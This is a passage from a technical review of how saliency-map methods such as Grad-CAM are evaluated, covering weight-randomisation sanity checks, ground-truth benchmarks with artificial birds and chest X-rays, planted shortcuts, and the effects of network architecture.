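They used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and randomised it in 17 steps. They also trained small networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). To compare the maps before and after, they calculated the rank correlation twice, once with the scores' signs and once with their absolute values. They also measured structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two maps *A* and *B* in small windows and averages the results. For each window,

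$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{c_1+2\,m_A m_B}{c_1+m_A^2+m_B^2}\times\frac{c_2+2\,v_{AB}}{c_2+v_A+v_B}$$

Here *m* is a map's mean within the window, *v* is its variance, $v_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical maps score 1.

Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation, failed. Their maps hardly changed, however many layers the researchers randomised. In one example, a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays and an untrained copy gave virtually indistinguishable guided backpropagation maps. Guided Grad-CAM had correlated best with occlusion maps when Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM, so a method can do well on one test and still fail the other.

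The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on whether the maps kept their signs. With signs, the rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layer was randomised. With absolute values, it stayed well above zero, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several more randomisation steps. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, traced the outline to the final multiplication of the gradients by the pixel values in these methods. When they left the multiplication out of integrated gradients, the SSIM after randomisation fell by almost half, and the maps looked random from the third randomisation step on. They advise users to compare maps with and without the multiplication.

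Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the verdict suggests. Measured by SSIM on Inception v3, its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. SSIM itself is probably the reason. Inception v3's last grid has 8 × 8 cells, each about 37 pixels wide once enlarged, while the SSIM windows were 5 pixels wide, so a Grad-CAM map is nearly flat within a window. Suppose two unrelated maps each have a variance of 0.0005 within a window, and $c_2$ is 0.0036, the usual value for maps scaled from −1 to 1. The second factor of the formula is then 0.0036/0.0046 = 0.78. For two unrelated, speckled gradient maps with a variance of 0.1, it is 0.02. Adebayo and colleagues checked that SSIM is close to zero between gradient maps and random noise, but they report no such check for two unrelated smooth maps.

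When the network was trained on shuffled labels, input gradients changed substantially and Grad-CAM's maps broke into more patches. Guided backpropagation's map also changed, but it still marked most of the digit, and a reader could easily have mistaken it for a sensible explanation.

### Why an untrained network marks edges

Adebayo and colleagues noticed that the maps of the failing methods resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that requires no training. They explained this using a network with a single random filter, followed by a ReLU and a sum over all positions. In this network, the gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights applied to that pixel, counting only the nearby positions where the filter's output is positive.

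The example image is a single row of pixels, dark on the left and bright on the right. The random filter multiplies each pixel's left neighbour by 2, the pixel itself by 1 and its right neighbour by −2.

| Pixel | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Filter output before ReLU | 1 | 1 | −7 | −3 | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient of the summed output | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

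In the uniform areas, all the positions around a pixel are active, so the gradient is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, whether the area is dark or bright. At the edge, the ReLU shuts off two positions, so the four pixels around them have a different gradient. The map therefore shows the edge even though the filter has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many layers.

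According to an analysis by Nie and colleagues that Adebayo and colleagues cite, guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, under certain conditions even when the network's weights are random.

An untrained network's map can still be somewhat informative, because the architecture alone picks out some structure. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) randomised the layers of a ResNet-34 from the top down and used deletion and insertion curves to score its DeepLift maps. DeepLift compares each unit's activity with its activity for a reference image. The scores became considerably worse as more layers were randomised, but in deletion the maps from the completely random network still did slightly better than noise. A map can therefore have a slightly better deletion area than a random order even if the network has learned nothing.

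### When both maps should mark the same object

An MNIST picture contains only a digit. A trained network has to use the digit, and an untrained network's map may also highlight it because nothing else in the picture activates the filters. The two maps can therefore be similar even if the saliency method is sound. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this undermines tests that compare such maps on ordinary datasets, including ImageNet, where most pictures show one object in the middle.

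They describe the problem as confounding: the task determines both what the network learns and which images the tester uses. To measure the effect of learning on the map of an image *x*, they average over the tasks *t* that the image could have come from:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\,P(t\mid x)$$

$S(x;M_t)$ is the map for a network trained on task *t*, and $S(x;M')$ is the map for an untrained one. The original test used only the natural task, such as naming the digit.

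Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use something other than the obvious object. In one, they cut the bottom half off some digits and trained a network to detect which pictures were cut. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some pictures of digits and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape. For a task with photographs, they put together two small ImageNet pictures, one from a group of five classes that included espresso and one from a group that included baboon. The correct label was always the class of the picture from the first group. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on these pairs to about 77% accuracy.

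On all these tasks, guided backpropagation gave different maps for the trained and the untrained network. For an input with two pictures, one of an espresso, the fine-tuned network's map highlighted only the espresso, while the maps for an untrained network and for a network without the fine-tuning highlighted both pictures. Input gradients behaved the same way, so the test no longer distinguished the two methods. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between saliency methods.

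Their evidence consists of example maps without similarity scores, and they didn't test Grad-CAM. The examples refute the idea that guided backpropagation ignores the network's weights altogether. But they don't make its maps of ordinary photographs more useful. If an untrained network would give nearly the same map of a centred bird, the map is no evidence that the trained network relies on the bird, even if it does rely on it.

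### Noisy maps and surviving layers

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from two conflicting results for guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation. Both methods did worse than gradient methods in cascading randomisation, but clearly better on three networks when the researchers replaced the most salient regions of 1,000 ImageNet images with blurred copies. Several of the researchers had helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation, so they had a stake in the question, and other tests, such as the retraining test by Hooker and colleagues, are less favourable to guided backpropagation. But the two faults that Binder and colleagues identified in the randomisation tests don't depend on which side is right about these methods.

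Noise improves a saliency map's score. A map of pure noise has, on average, zero covariance with any other map, so the SSIM between them is close to its minimum, which counts as a good score. Binder and colleagues prove that, for given means and non-negative covariance, no map can score better than one with zero covariance. Input gradients in deep networks vary almost like noise from pixel to pixel, so part of their good score doesn't depend on what the network has learned.

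The second is that cascading randomisation leaves the lower layers intact until late in the test. If those layers don't respond to a smooth patch of lake, no head on top of them can either, so a faithful map leaves the lake blank before and after randomisation. Places with strong activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose one group of activations is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size. By a theorem in the paper, if random weights give the strong group a positive total, the chance that the weak group's total is at least as large is at most about 3%.

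Randomising only the network's head changes Grad-CAM's channel weights but leaves the feature maps unchanged. A place where many feature maps are strong is likely to stand out under almost any weights, so we should expect some similarity between the Grad-CAM maps from before and after randomisation.

Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the end of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores remained clearly correlated with the original ones. The saliency map hardly changed, which was correct because the network's behaviour had hardly changed either. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation affects a method's maps at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

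### Revised tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test. They recommend randomising from the bottom up, or all at once, so that no learned layers remain below the random ones. They also warn against taking absolute values, which removes the signs, and against rescaling each map by its minimum and maximum, because a single extreme pixel can change the whole scale.

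One of their two new versions, Smooth MPRT, reduces noise in the maps. It adds random noise to the image 50 times, averages the 50 resulting maps for the original network and for the randomised one, and compares the two averages. Input gradients then did worse than before, as Binder and colleagues would predict, while guided backpropagation was barely affected. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. So the noise that averaging can remove explains about a tenth of the gap.

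The other version, Efficient MPRT, avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It sorts a map's scores into bins, calculates the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram, and measures the relative rise once the whole network is random:

$$q=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here *e* is the original map and $\hat e$ is the map of the random network. The idea is that the random network has learned nothing to explain, so its map should be more disordered. An edge detector correctly scores exactly zero, because its map doesn't depend on the network. But a histogram doesn't record where values are in the map, so a map whose highlighted region moved from the boat to the sky would also score zero if its distribution of values stayed the same. Grad-CAM could even get a negative score for a map that had changed completely, if the random weights made most cells negative and the ReLU set them to zero.

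There is no standard procedure for randomising the weights. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists randomising the whole network, randomising separate layers, and randomising from the top down or from the bottom up. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises only the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16, and *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers picked at random. *What Pixels Are Enough?* randomises every weight and reports a correlation of 0.278 between its masks before and after randomisation, on 100 ImageNet images. Such a figure can't be compared with one from a study that randomised only the head.

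### CAM methods on brain scans

The study of brain scans by Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues gives the most detailed recent results for Grad-CAM and related methods. Using 60 images and five sets of random weights, they applied cascading randomisation to an EfficientNet-B1 trained to recognise brain tumours. The table shows the absolute value of the rank correlation between the original map and the map after randomisation, at three depths.

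| Method | Head only | Down to a middle block | Down to an early block |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.265 | 0.276 | 0.304 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.330 | 0.278 | 0.302 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.487 | 0.275 | 0.285 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.683 | 0.355 | 0.364 |
| LayerCAM | 0.920 | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Eigen-CAM | 1.000 | 0.539 | 0.387 |

Eigen-CAM scores 1.000 because it extracts the main pattern in the feature maps without using the class score, so changes to the head cannot affect it. LayerCAM uses the class score, but it weights each cell by its own gradient and drops the negative gradients. With a random head, about half the gradients are positive, and LayerCAM adds up the corresponding feature maps. The layer has over a thousand channels, so any random half of them probably gives nearly the same total. Grad-CAM keeps the negative weights, so the feature maps partly cancel in a way that depends on which channels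 have negative weights. Grad-CAM++, which also relies on positive gradients, falls in between.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues conclude that image structure, rather than what the model learned, largely determines the maps of Eigen-CAM and LayerCAM. The head-only result doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the convolutional layers still had their trained weights. When the researchers randomised some of those weights as well, Eigen-CAM's correlation fell to 0.539. Its maps do depend on learned features, but not on how the network uses them to choose a class, which is reason enough not to use Eigen-CAM to explain why a network predicted "glioma".

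Grad-CAM's remaining correlation of 0.330 may be close to chance, because the measure ignores the sign of the correlation and even unrelated maps therefore score above zero. The last grid has 8 × 8 cells, and two unrelated rankings of 64 independent cells would have an average absolute correlation of about 0.10. But neighbouring cells tend to have similar values, and if a map had only about ten independent areas, the average would be 0.27. The study does not compare unrelated maps, such as those of two different scans, which would show whether 0.330 is above chance.

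At the two deeper stages, the results varied so much between sets of random weights that the order of the gradient methods isn't meaningful. For Grad-CAM, the standard deviation was about 0.09, much larger than the difference between its result and that of HiResCAM or XGrad-CAM. The researchers therefore don't use the test to rank these methods.

### Why passing is not enough

A saliency method that never responds to the network's weights can't explain what the network learned, so a faithful method must respond to them. This requirement applies to the method as a whole, and only where randomising the weights changes which parts of the image affect the output. A single map may stay the same after randomisation and still be faithful, for example when the image contains only one digit or when a skip connection bypasses the randomised layer.

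*Local Additive Feature Attribution* states that a method can pass the tests and still be uninformative. An extreme example is a program that seeds a random number generator with the network's weights and colours the image with the output. The resulting map changes completely whenever a weight changes, but has no connection with the image. The tests detect whether the weights affect the map, but not whether they affect it in the right way.

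XGrad-CAM's maps depend on the network's weights, but they scored worse than Grad-CAM's on tests of faithfulness. After randomisation down to the early block, their correlation with the original maps was as low as Grad-CAM's. On the same collection of brain scans, XGrad-CAM's insertion area was 0.69, compared with 0.82 for Grad-CAM (higher is better), and its deletion area was 0.55, compared with 0.47 (lower is better). Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suspect that its formula breaks down on EfficientNet, whose activations can be negative. Even if it does, the maps would still change when the weights are randomised.

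A saliency method can also be unfaithful for reasons that randomisation tests do not detect. Grad-CAM passed the randomisation tests of 2018, but on a network built by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, it highlighted animals that could not affect the network's output. It did so even though its channel weights depended on what the network had learned.

A small change can make a failing method pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) compares each pixel's score for the chosen class with its scores for the other classes, and blanks the pixels that lose the comparison. Gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation both pass with this change. It may well remove irrelevant pixels, as the paper suggests, but passing the checks doesn't show that it does. Randomizing the weights changes which class wins at each pixel, so the map would change even if the comparison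 picked the wrong pixels in the trained network.

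## Can a saliency map be checked against a known answer?

Randomisation tests show whether a map depends on the network's weights, but not whether it marks the right places. Checking that directly requires knowing the right places beforehand. Many researchers use outlines that people have drawn around the object or the disease. Others build images in which they control which features reveal the class.

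### The pointing game and intersection over union

The pointing game uses only the highest value in a saliency map. The map scores a hit if this peak falls inside the annotated region, and the hit rate is the share of maps that do so. Intersection over union (IoU) compares areas instead. The tester chooses a threshold, counts every pixel above it as highlighted, and compares the highlighted region *H* with the annotated region *G*:

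$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|H\cap G|}{|H\cup G|}$$

Suppose an object covers 40 cells of a grid, and the map highlights 60 cells, 30 of them on the object. The two regions cover 40 + 60 − 30 = 70 cells, so the IoU is 30/70 = 0.43. A higher threshold might leave 30 highlighted cells, 25 of them on the object, and the same map would score 25/45 = 0.56. To avoid marking a method down because of a poor threshold, Draelos and Carin tried 49 thresholds for each method, network and class, and kept the best.

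Hit rates depend heavily on the target's size and position. In the chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, the peak of DenseNet-121's Grad-CAM map fell on an enlarged heart 96.4% of the time at one hospital, but on thickened pleura (the thin lining around the lungs) only 5.3% of the time at another site. The heart fills much of the image's centre, so a fixed spot near there would probably have a high hit rate too.

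### Why a truthful map can score badly

Draelos and Carin argue that overlap with an object can't measure faithfulness. If a network recognises trains by the tracks, a faithful map highlights the tracks and barely overlaps with the train. A tester who relies on IoU would then reject the method even though its map correctly shows what the network used.

In their own measurements, choosing by overlap would have favoured Grad-CAM, the method with the known error. On the altered ResNet-34 for which HiResCAM provably shows each cell's contribution, Grad-CAM's average IoU was 31.8% and HiResCAM's was 29.1%. For sofas, the figures were 36.3% and 28.3%.

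*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports an average IoU of 0.72 between Grad-CAM maps and radiologists' outlines of lesions on 912 images, and a hit rate of 91%. These high scores show that the maps would help someone find the lesions, but not that the network needed the lesions to reach its answer. The radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when they had the maps, but they had already read the same scans without them, so a second look may explain part of the gain.

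Once a saliency method is known to be right, low overlap between its map and the object is evidence about the network. Draelos and Carin infer from HiResCAM's low IoU that their networks made some use of background and neighbouring objects. They may be right, but IoU also falls when a network uses only a small part of the object. A map that covers only a dog's face, a fifth of the dog, has an IoU of 0.2 with no saliency on the background. The share of saliency that falls inside the object distinguishes these cases better.

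Draelos and Carin claim that only a proof can establish that a method is faithful to a type of model. This standard is too strict to be useful for heads with several layers, where neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM has such a proof. An experiment with a known answer can expose a method's errors and measure their size, though it can't prove that the method is always right.

### The chest X-ray benchmark

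The best-known comparison with human annotations is a study by Saporta and colleagues, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes it as a test of seven widely used saliency methods on ten conditions that doctors commonly diagnose from X-rays. Radiologists outlined each finding pixel by pixel. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) explains that three other radiologists then annotated the same images, and that their agreement with the outlines served as the human benchmark. Grad-CAM generally located the findings better than the other six methods, but all seven did worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologists on small findings and those with complicated shapes.

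A miss in this test may occur because the network used evidence elsewhere, Grad-CAM misrepresented the network, the map was too coarse, or the network didn't detect the finding. The benchmark alone can't separate these causes, but the 2026 study by Chapagai and colleagues used the same annotations and helps narrow them down. The radiologists' hit rate was 88.8%, compared with Grad-CAM's 57.5% on DenseNet-121 and 38.1% on the transformer.

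Averaging the gradients can't be the cause on DenseNet-121, because the network has a pooled head. Coarseness may well contribute. The last grid has 10 × 10 cells for a radiograph 320 pixels wide, so each cell is 32 pixels across. Missed findings account for another part, since there is no reason to expect a map to highlight a lesion that the network didn't detect. DenseNet-121's hit rate was 54.1% over all 827 annotated findings in this collection, but 68.7% over those that the network flagged as present.

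For the transformer, the same restriction lowered the hit rate from 36.8% to 15.1%. If the transformer's correct answers relied on the lesions, a faithful map's hit rate should have risen. The drop fits the study's other evidence that Grad-CAM explains this transformer poorly, although the transformer could also have used cues outside the lesions.

Localisation and classification accuracy did not rise and fall together across hospitals. DenseNet-121's hit rate was 48.7% at the hospital that supplied the training data and 32.7% on radiographs from Vietnam, while its AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random patient with a finding above one without it) rose from 0.829 to 0.893. The comparison is rough because the mix of findings and the quality of the labels differed between the sites, but it does not support treating a low hit rate as a sign that a classifier is inaccurate.

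Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether the location a map highlights can help identify wrong predictions. They divided the share of saliency inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest covers, so a uniform map scores 1. DenseNet-121's median scores were between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and false alarms. Adding this score to an error detector based on the network's confidence improved the detector's AUROC by at most 0.011. On the Vietnamese radiographs, 56.6% of the findings that DenseNet-121 flagged were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred maps reduced it only to 50.3%. At the training hospital, selecting findings by their maps slightly increased the share that were false.

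These results don't show that Grad-CAM is unfaithful. A model can raise a false alarm because of a real shadow in the lung, and a faithful map would then highlight the lung. But these data don't support a doctor treating a sensibly placed heatmap as confirmation of the diagnosis.

### Birds with removable parts

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish between knowing which features determine the correct label and knowing which features influenced the model's output. A saliency map's faithfulness can be tested only against the second kind of known answer, and an outline of a tumour provides at most the first.

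In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) obtained the second kind by drawing artificial birds whose parts they could remove. They designed 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 wings, which allow 2,592 combinations, and picked 50 of these as species. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects.

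The training images include birds with missing parts. For these, every species that has the remaining parts counts as a correct answer. A bird without a beak is therefore a familiar input, and the tester doesn't need to cover the beak with a grey square. This removes the main weakness of deletion tests on photographs.

To test a saliency map, Hesse and colleagues remove one part at a time and record how far the class score falls. They then add up the saliency within each part and calculate the rank correlation ρ between the two lists. The result, averaged over the images, is

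$$\text{SD}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\bar\rho}{2}$$

A score of 1 means the map ranked the parts perfectly, and 0.5 means its ranking was unrelated to their effects. Other tests check whether the network's prediction stays the same when only the highlighted parts remain, and whether it changes when they are removed. Maps are also penalized for highlighting parts whose removal lowers the class score by less than 5%.

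Across 24 combinations of methods and networks, every method was weak at ranking the parts by importance. Grad-CAM worked better on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 than on ViT-B/16. Grad-CAM and RISE also tended to omit parts that mattered, and Hesse and colleagues suspect that coarse maps don't suit such small parts. A single cell of ResNet-50's last grid is 32 pixels wide and could easily contain both an eye and a beak. The ranking of the methods changed between networks, so a good result on one architecture doesn't carry over to another.

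One of the tests compares the map with a set of parts sufficient to identify the species. When several sets are sufficient, the test uses whichever matches the map best, so a map can get a perfect score by highlighting parts the network didn't use. For example, if a species can be identified from either its beak and tail or its wings and feet, a map that highlights the wings and feet gets a perfect score even when the network used the beak and tail. The removal test doesn't have this fault, because it measures what the network responded to.

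Like occlusion, however, the removal test treats the parts as if they acted separately, as Hesse and colleagues acknowledge.

Another objection is that real photographs are more complicated than the test images. Hesse and colleagues tried adding real backgrounds and textured parts, but their networks learned to ignore these and the results hardly changed. This is reassuring about the birds, but less so about networks in use, which often rely on the background. The researchers recommend testing on natural images as well. In 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the removal of parts to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and found significant limitations in nine widely used explanation methods. They focused on methods that don't use the model's internals, which excludes Grad-CAM.

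### Grids and pasted objects

A grid test combines several photographs into one image and computes the saliency map for a class that appears in only some of them. The score is usually the share of saliency that falls on the photographs containing that class. If one of four equal tiles contains the class, a uniform map scores 25%. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe one version, called Focus, and object that such tests check only where the saliency falls, not how much each region contributed.

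The test assumes that the network relies on the tile that contains the object, but it may rely on other tiles. For example, a photograph of a harbour may raise the score for "boat" even if the boat is in the next tile. Hesse and colleagues add that a grid is unlike the images the network was trained on, so the network may behave unusually on one.

If Grad-CAM's map spills into the wrong tile on a ResNet, where the averaging does no harm, the low score reflects either the network's behaviour or the large image area that each cell depends on. On a head like VGG-16's, the spill may be an error in Grad-CAM. Distinguishing these causes requires a network that cannot use one of the tiles, like the one Taimeskhanov and colleagues built.

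Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also describe a test that uses photographs of places with objects pasted onto them, each labelled with both the object and the scene. One network learns to name the object and another the scene, so their maps of the same picture should differ. This resembles the two-object tasks of Yona and Greenfeld. The test can show that a method responds to the task, but a difference between two maps doesn't show that either one is accurate.

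### Planted shortcuts

A tester can also plant a shortcut in the training data, such as a tag that appears only on images of one class. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, using a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background as shortcuts. For the hands, the network had to estimate the child's stage of development, and the tag "MGH" marked the children who had not reached puberty.

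They tested whether the network used the planted shortcut or ignored it. They added the shortcut to images that the network had assigned to other classes, and counted how often the answer switched to the class paired with the shortcut. A network counted as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% of the answers switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every shortcut and class.

The researchers then showed both kinds of network an image with the tag. They used structural similarity (SSIM), where 1 means identical, to compare each saliency map with an ideal map that marked only the tag. A useful method should score high for the network that relied on the tag and low for the one that didn't.

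| Method | Hands, relied on tag | Hands, normal | Dogs, relied on tag | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog images, the scores for the two networks were almost the same, and input gradients matched the tag slightly better for the network that ignored it. A highlighted tag was therefore weak evidence that the network depended on it. SSIM may have inflated the scores for both networks, because it rewards two maps for being blank in the same places and the ideal map is blank outside the tag. Even so, the small gap between the networks' scores would remain a problem. All four methods also did poorly at revealing the blurred background.

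None of these four methods is Grad-CAM. The closest result for Grad-CAM comes from Setpal and Liu's work with Waterbirds images, where the maps showed that the network relied on the background. But the researchers knew what to look for and had the right images to test it.

A user who doesn't know about the shortcut may have only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks' maps on such images and concluded that the maps would not reveal the fault. For the hands, the similarity was 0.75 with guided backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 with the other methods, so the maps from those methods did differ. But the maps of two normal networks might differ as much, and the study's main comparison has no such control. A user would also need a normal network for comparison, and would still not know what had caused the difference. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is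 more hopeful, suggesting in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. Without explanations, the median rating for a network that relied on a shortcut was 4. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, even when the researchers had warned participants about possible shortcuts. The maps made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the network. Only participants who had the warning and used TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a network responds to a concept the user chooses, gave a median of 2.

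### Simulated lesions

Several recent benchmarks plant evidence in medical or abstract images. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses two of them. The first, XAI-TRIS, has 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels, in which a shape made of four blocks determines the class and the rest is noise, so the correct map marks only the pixels of the shape. The second adds artificial lesions to brain scans.

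This answer describes the data, and it can differ from what the network uses. Suppose pixel *a* contains the class signal plus some noise, and pixel *b* contains only the same noise. A good network computes *a* − *b*, which removes the noise. Pixel *b*, a suppressor variable, contains no information about the class by itself, but the network depends on it. If a map marks *b*, such a benchmark counts that as a false positive, even though *b* influenced the output. The benchmark's results are therefore useful to someone searching for the disease but misleading as a test of faithfulness.

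A network can also score well without learning the planted rule. In *FunnyNodules*, Gallée, Xiong and colleagues (2025) generate abstract shapes resembling lung nodules, with six adjustable attributes that determine a grade from 1 to 5. Under one rule, a round outline lowers the grade if the nodule has no internal structure and raises it if it does. With 1,800 training images, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 graded at least 99.8% of test images to within one point. But when Gallée and colleagues varied only the roundness, the networks they tested followed the rule only for nodules without internal structure. A map that contradicts the rule may accurately reflect how the network works. The dataset provides an exact mask for each attribute, but testers need to confirm that the network responds when they vary an attribute before they use its mask as the correct answer.

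*Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images* (2026) objects that geometric shapes pasted onto healthy scans don't resemble real disease well enough, and that experts' annotations of real scans can miss lesions or include healthy tissue. It proposes using generative networks to place realistic lesions at chosen locations in brain scans. The resulting images are more like those hospitals use, but the tester may have less control over them. If the generator leaves faint traces elsewhere in the scan, a classifier could learn to detect those instead, and a faithful map would then highlight areas the benchmark labels lesion-free.

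## Why do saliency maps differ between network architectures?

Grad-CAM did better on some networks than on others in the tests with artificial birds. The architecture determines how coarse the map is and which pixels each of its cells depends on, so two networks can produce different maps even when they use the same evidence.

### Coarse and fine grids

For a 224 × 224 pixel image, the last convolutional layer has 14 × 14 cells in VGG-16 and 7 × 7 in ResNet-50, so each cell is 16 pixels wide in VGG-16 and 32 in ResNet-50. If both networks recognise a disease from a 16-pixel-wide lesion that exactly fills one VGG-16 cell, and each map highlights only the cell containing the lesion, the map's overlap with the lesion's outline (IoU) is 1 for VGG-16 and 16²/32² = 0.25 for ResNet-50, even though both networks use the same evidence.

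Enlarging the map hides the cause of this difference. Bilinear interpolation turns a single bright cell into a smooth blob that fades to zero one cell's width from its centre. The blob is 64 pixels wide for ResNet-50 and 32 for VGG-16, so a reader could easily conclude that ResNet-50 used more of the surroundings. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* (Sigut, Fumero and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by displaying the original cells without interpolation, so the reader can count them. Grad-CAM can also miss thin objects. Selvaraju and colleagues show a photograph in which it failed to highlight some bicycles, and they suspect that a 14 × 14 grid is too coarse for such thin shapes.

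*Inconsistency between Human Observation and Deep Learning Models* compared regions marked by people with saliency maps from three networks that diagnose drowning from postmortem CT scans. The median IoU between the maps and the marked regions was 0.48 for AlexNet, 0.34 for VGG-16 and 0.14 for InResV2, a much deeper network. InResV2's maps covered the marked region completely, but only 14% of their highlighted area lay inside it, so they highlighted about seven times as much area as people did. The paper describes these maps as coarse-grained, which may explain much of the difference between the networks. InResV2 may also have used a wider area than people would, and IoU cannot distinguish between these explanations.

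### The pixels behind each cell

The width of a cell's receptive field follows from the filter widths $k$ and strides $s$ of the layers before it:

$$r=1+\sum_{l}(k_l-1)\prod_{m<l}s_m$$

For the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 this gives 196 pixels, less than the width of the image, whereas ResNet-50's 483 pixels exceed it.

The top-left cell in VGG-16 depends only on pixels within about 106 pixels of the top and left edges, so its brightness cannot be due to an object in the right half of the picture. In ResNet-50, an object there can affect the top-left cell. In EfficientNets, every cell depends on every pixel, because the network rescales each channel by a factor calculated from the whole feature map. The pixels near a cell's centre usually have the most influence, so the practical difference is smaller than these limits suggest. Still, a bright corner is better evidence of an object's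 location in VGG-16 than in ResNet-50.

### Which layer the map comes from

A saliency map computed at the last convolutional layer leaves out a different part of each network. After that layer, ResNet-50 has only pooling and one linear layer, while VGG-16 has a pooling step and three fully connected layers. Using VGG-16's feature maps from after that pooling step also reduces the grid from 14 × 14 cells to 7 × 7.

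Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps located objects less and less well when made from earlier layers. In a 200-layer ResNet, the maps differed little between most neighbouring layers but changed sharply where the network reduced the size of its feature maps. Maps from the end of the network marked the right animals for "cat" and "dog", but maps from earlier groups of layers, which have finer grids, did not. Filters in those earlier layers respond to edges and textures, which occur all over the picture, and Grad-CAM's single weight per channel cannot select the edges that belong to a cat.

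Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, measured how much the choice of layer matters. They ran a grid test with four photographs of different classes, using only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. They repeated the test at layers from the first to the last in seven convolutional networks, including VGG-19, ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet.

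Grad-CAM did well near the last layer and poorly everywhere else. At the input of VGG-19, it marked edges in all four photographs, and its median score was below the 25% that a uniform map would get. Gradient times input and integrated gradients, which researchers usually apply to pixels, improved steadily with depth and did about as well as Grad-CAM at the last layer. A study that compares Grad-CAM at the last layer with integrated gradients at the pixels therefore compares depths as well as methods. The deeper map is easier to get right because it has to account for only the last few steps of the calculation.

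In a stricter version of the test, Rao and colleagues gave each photograph its own classifier head, which pooled only that photograph's cells. They then placed two photographs of the same class in opposite corners. Grad-CAM highlighted both, although only one could affect the score. Pooling makes Grad-CAM's gradient averaging harmless only when the pooling covers the whole grid. Here each head pooled a quarter of the cells, so the gradients were zero in the rest, and averaging spread that quarter's weight over the whole grid. Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave almost no saliency to the photographs that could not affect the score.

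### Patterns from downsampling and normalisation

Networks shrink their feature maps in different ways, and some of these leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradients. ResNets use convolutions with a stride of 2, in which the filter moves two pixels at a time. Herdt and colleagues give the example of a 2 × 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1. At this stride the filter positions don't overlap, so each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight. The gradient of the summed output is therefore −1 at one pixel in every block of four and 1 at the other three, regardless of the image. With a 3 × 3 filter, each pixel is multiplied by one, two or four of the nine weights, depending on its position, which also produces a checkerboard.

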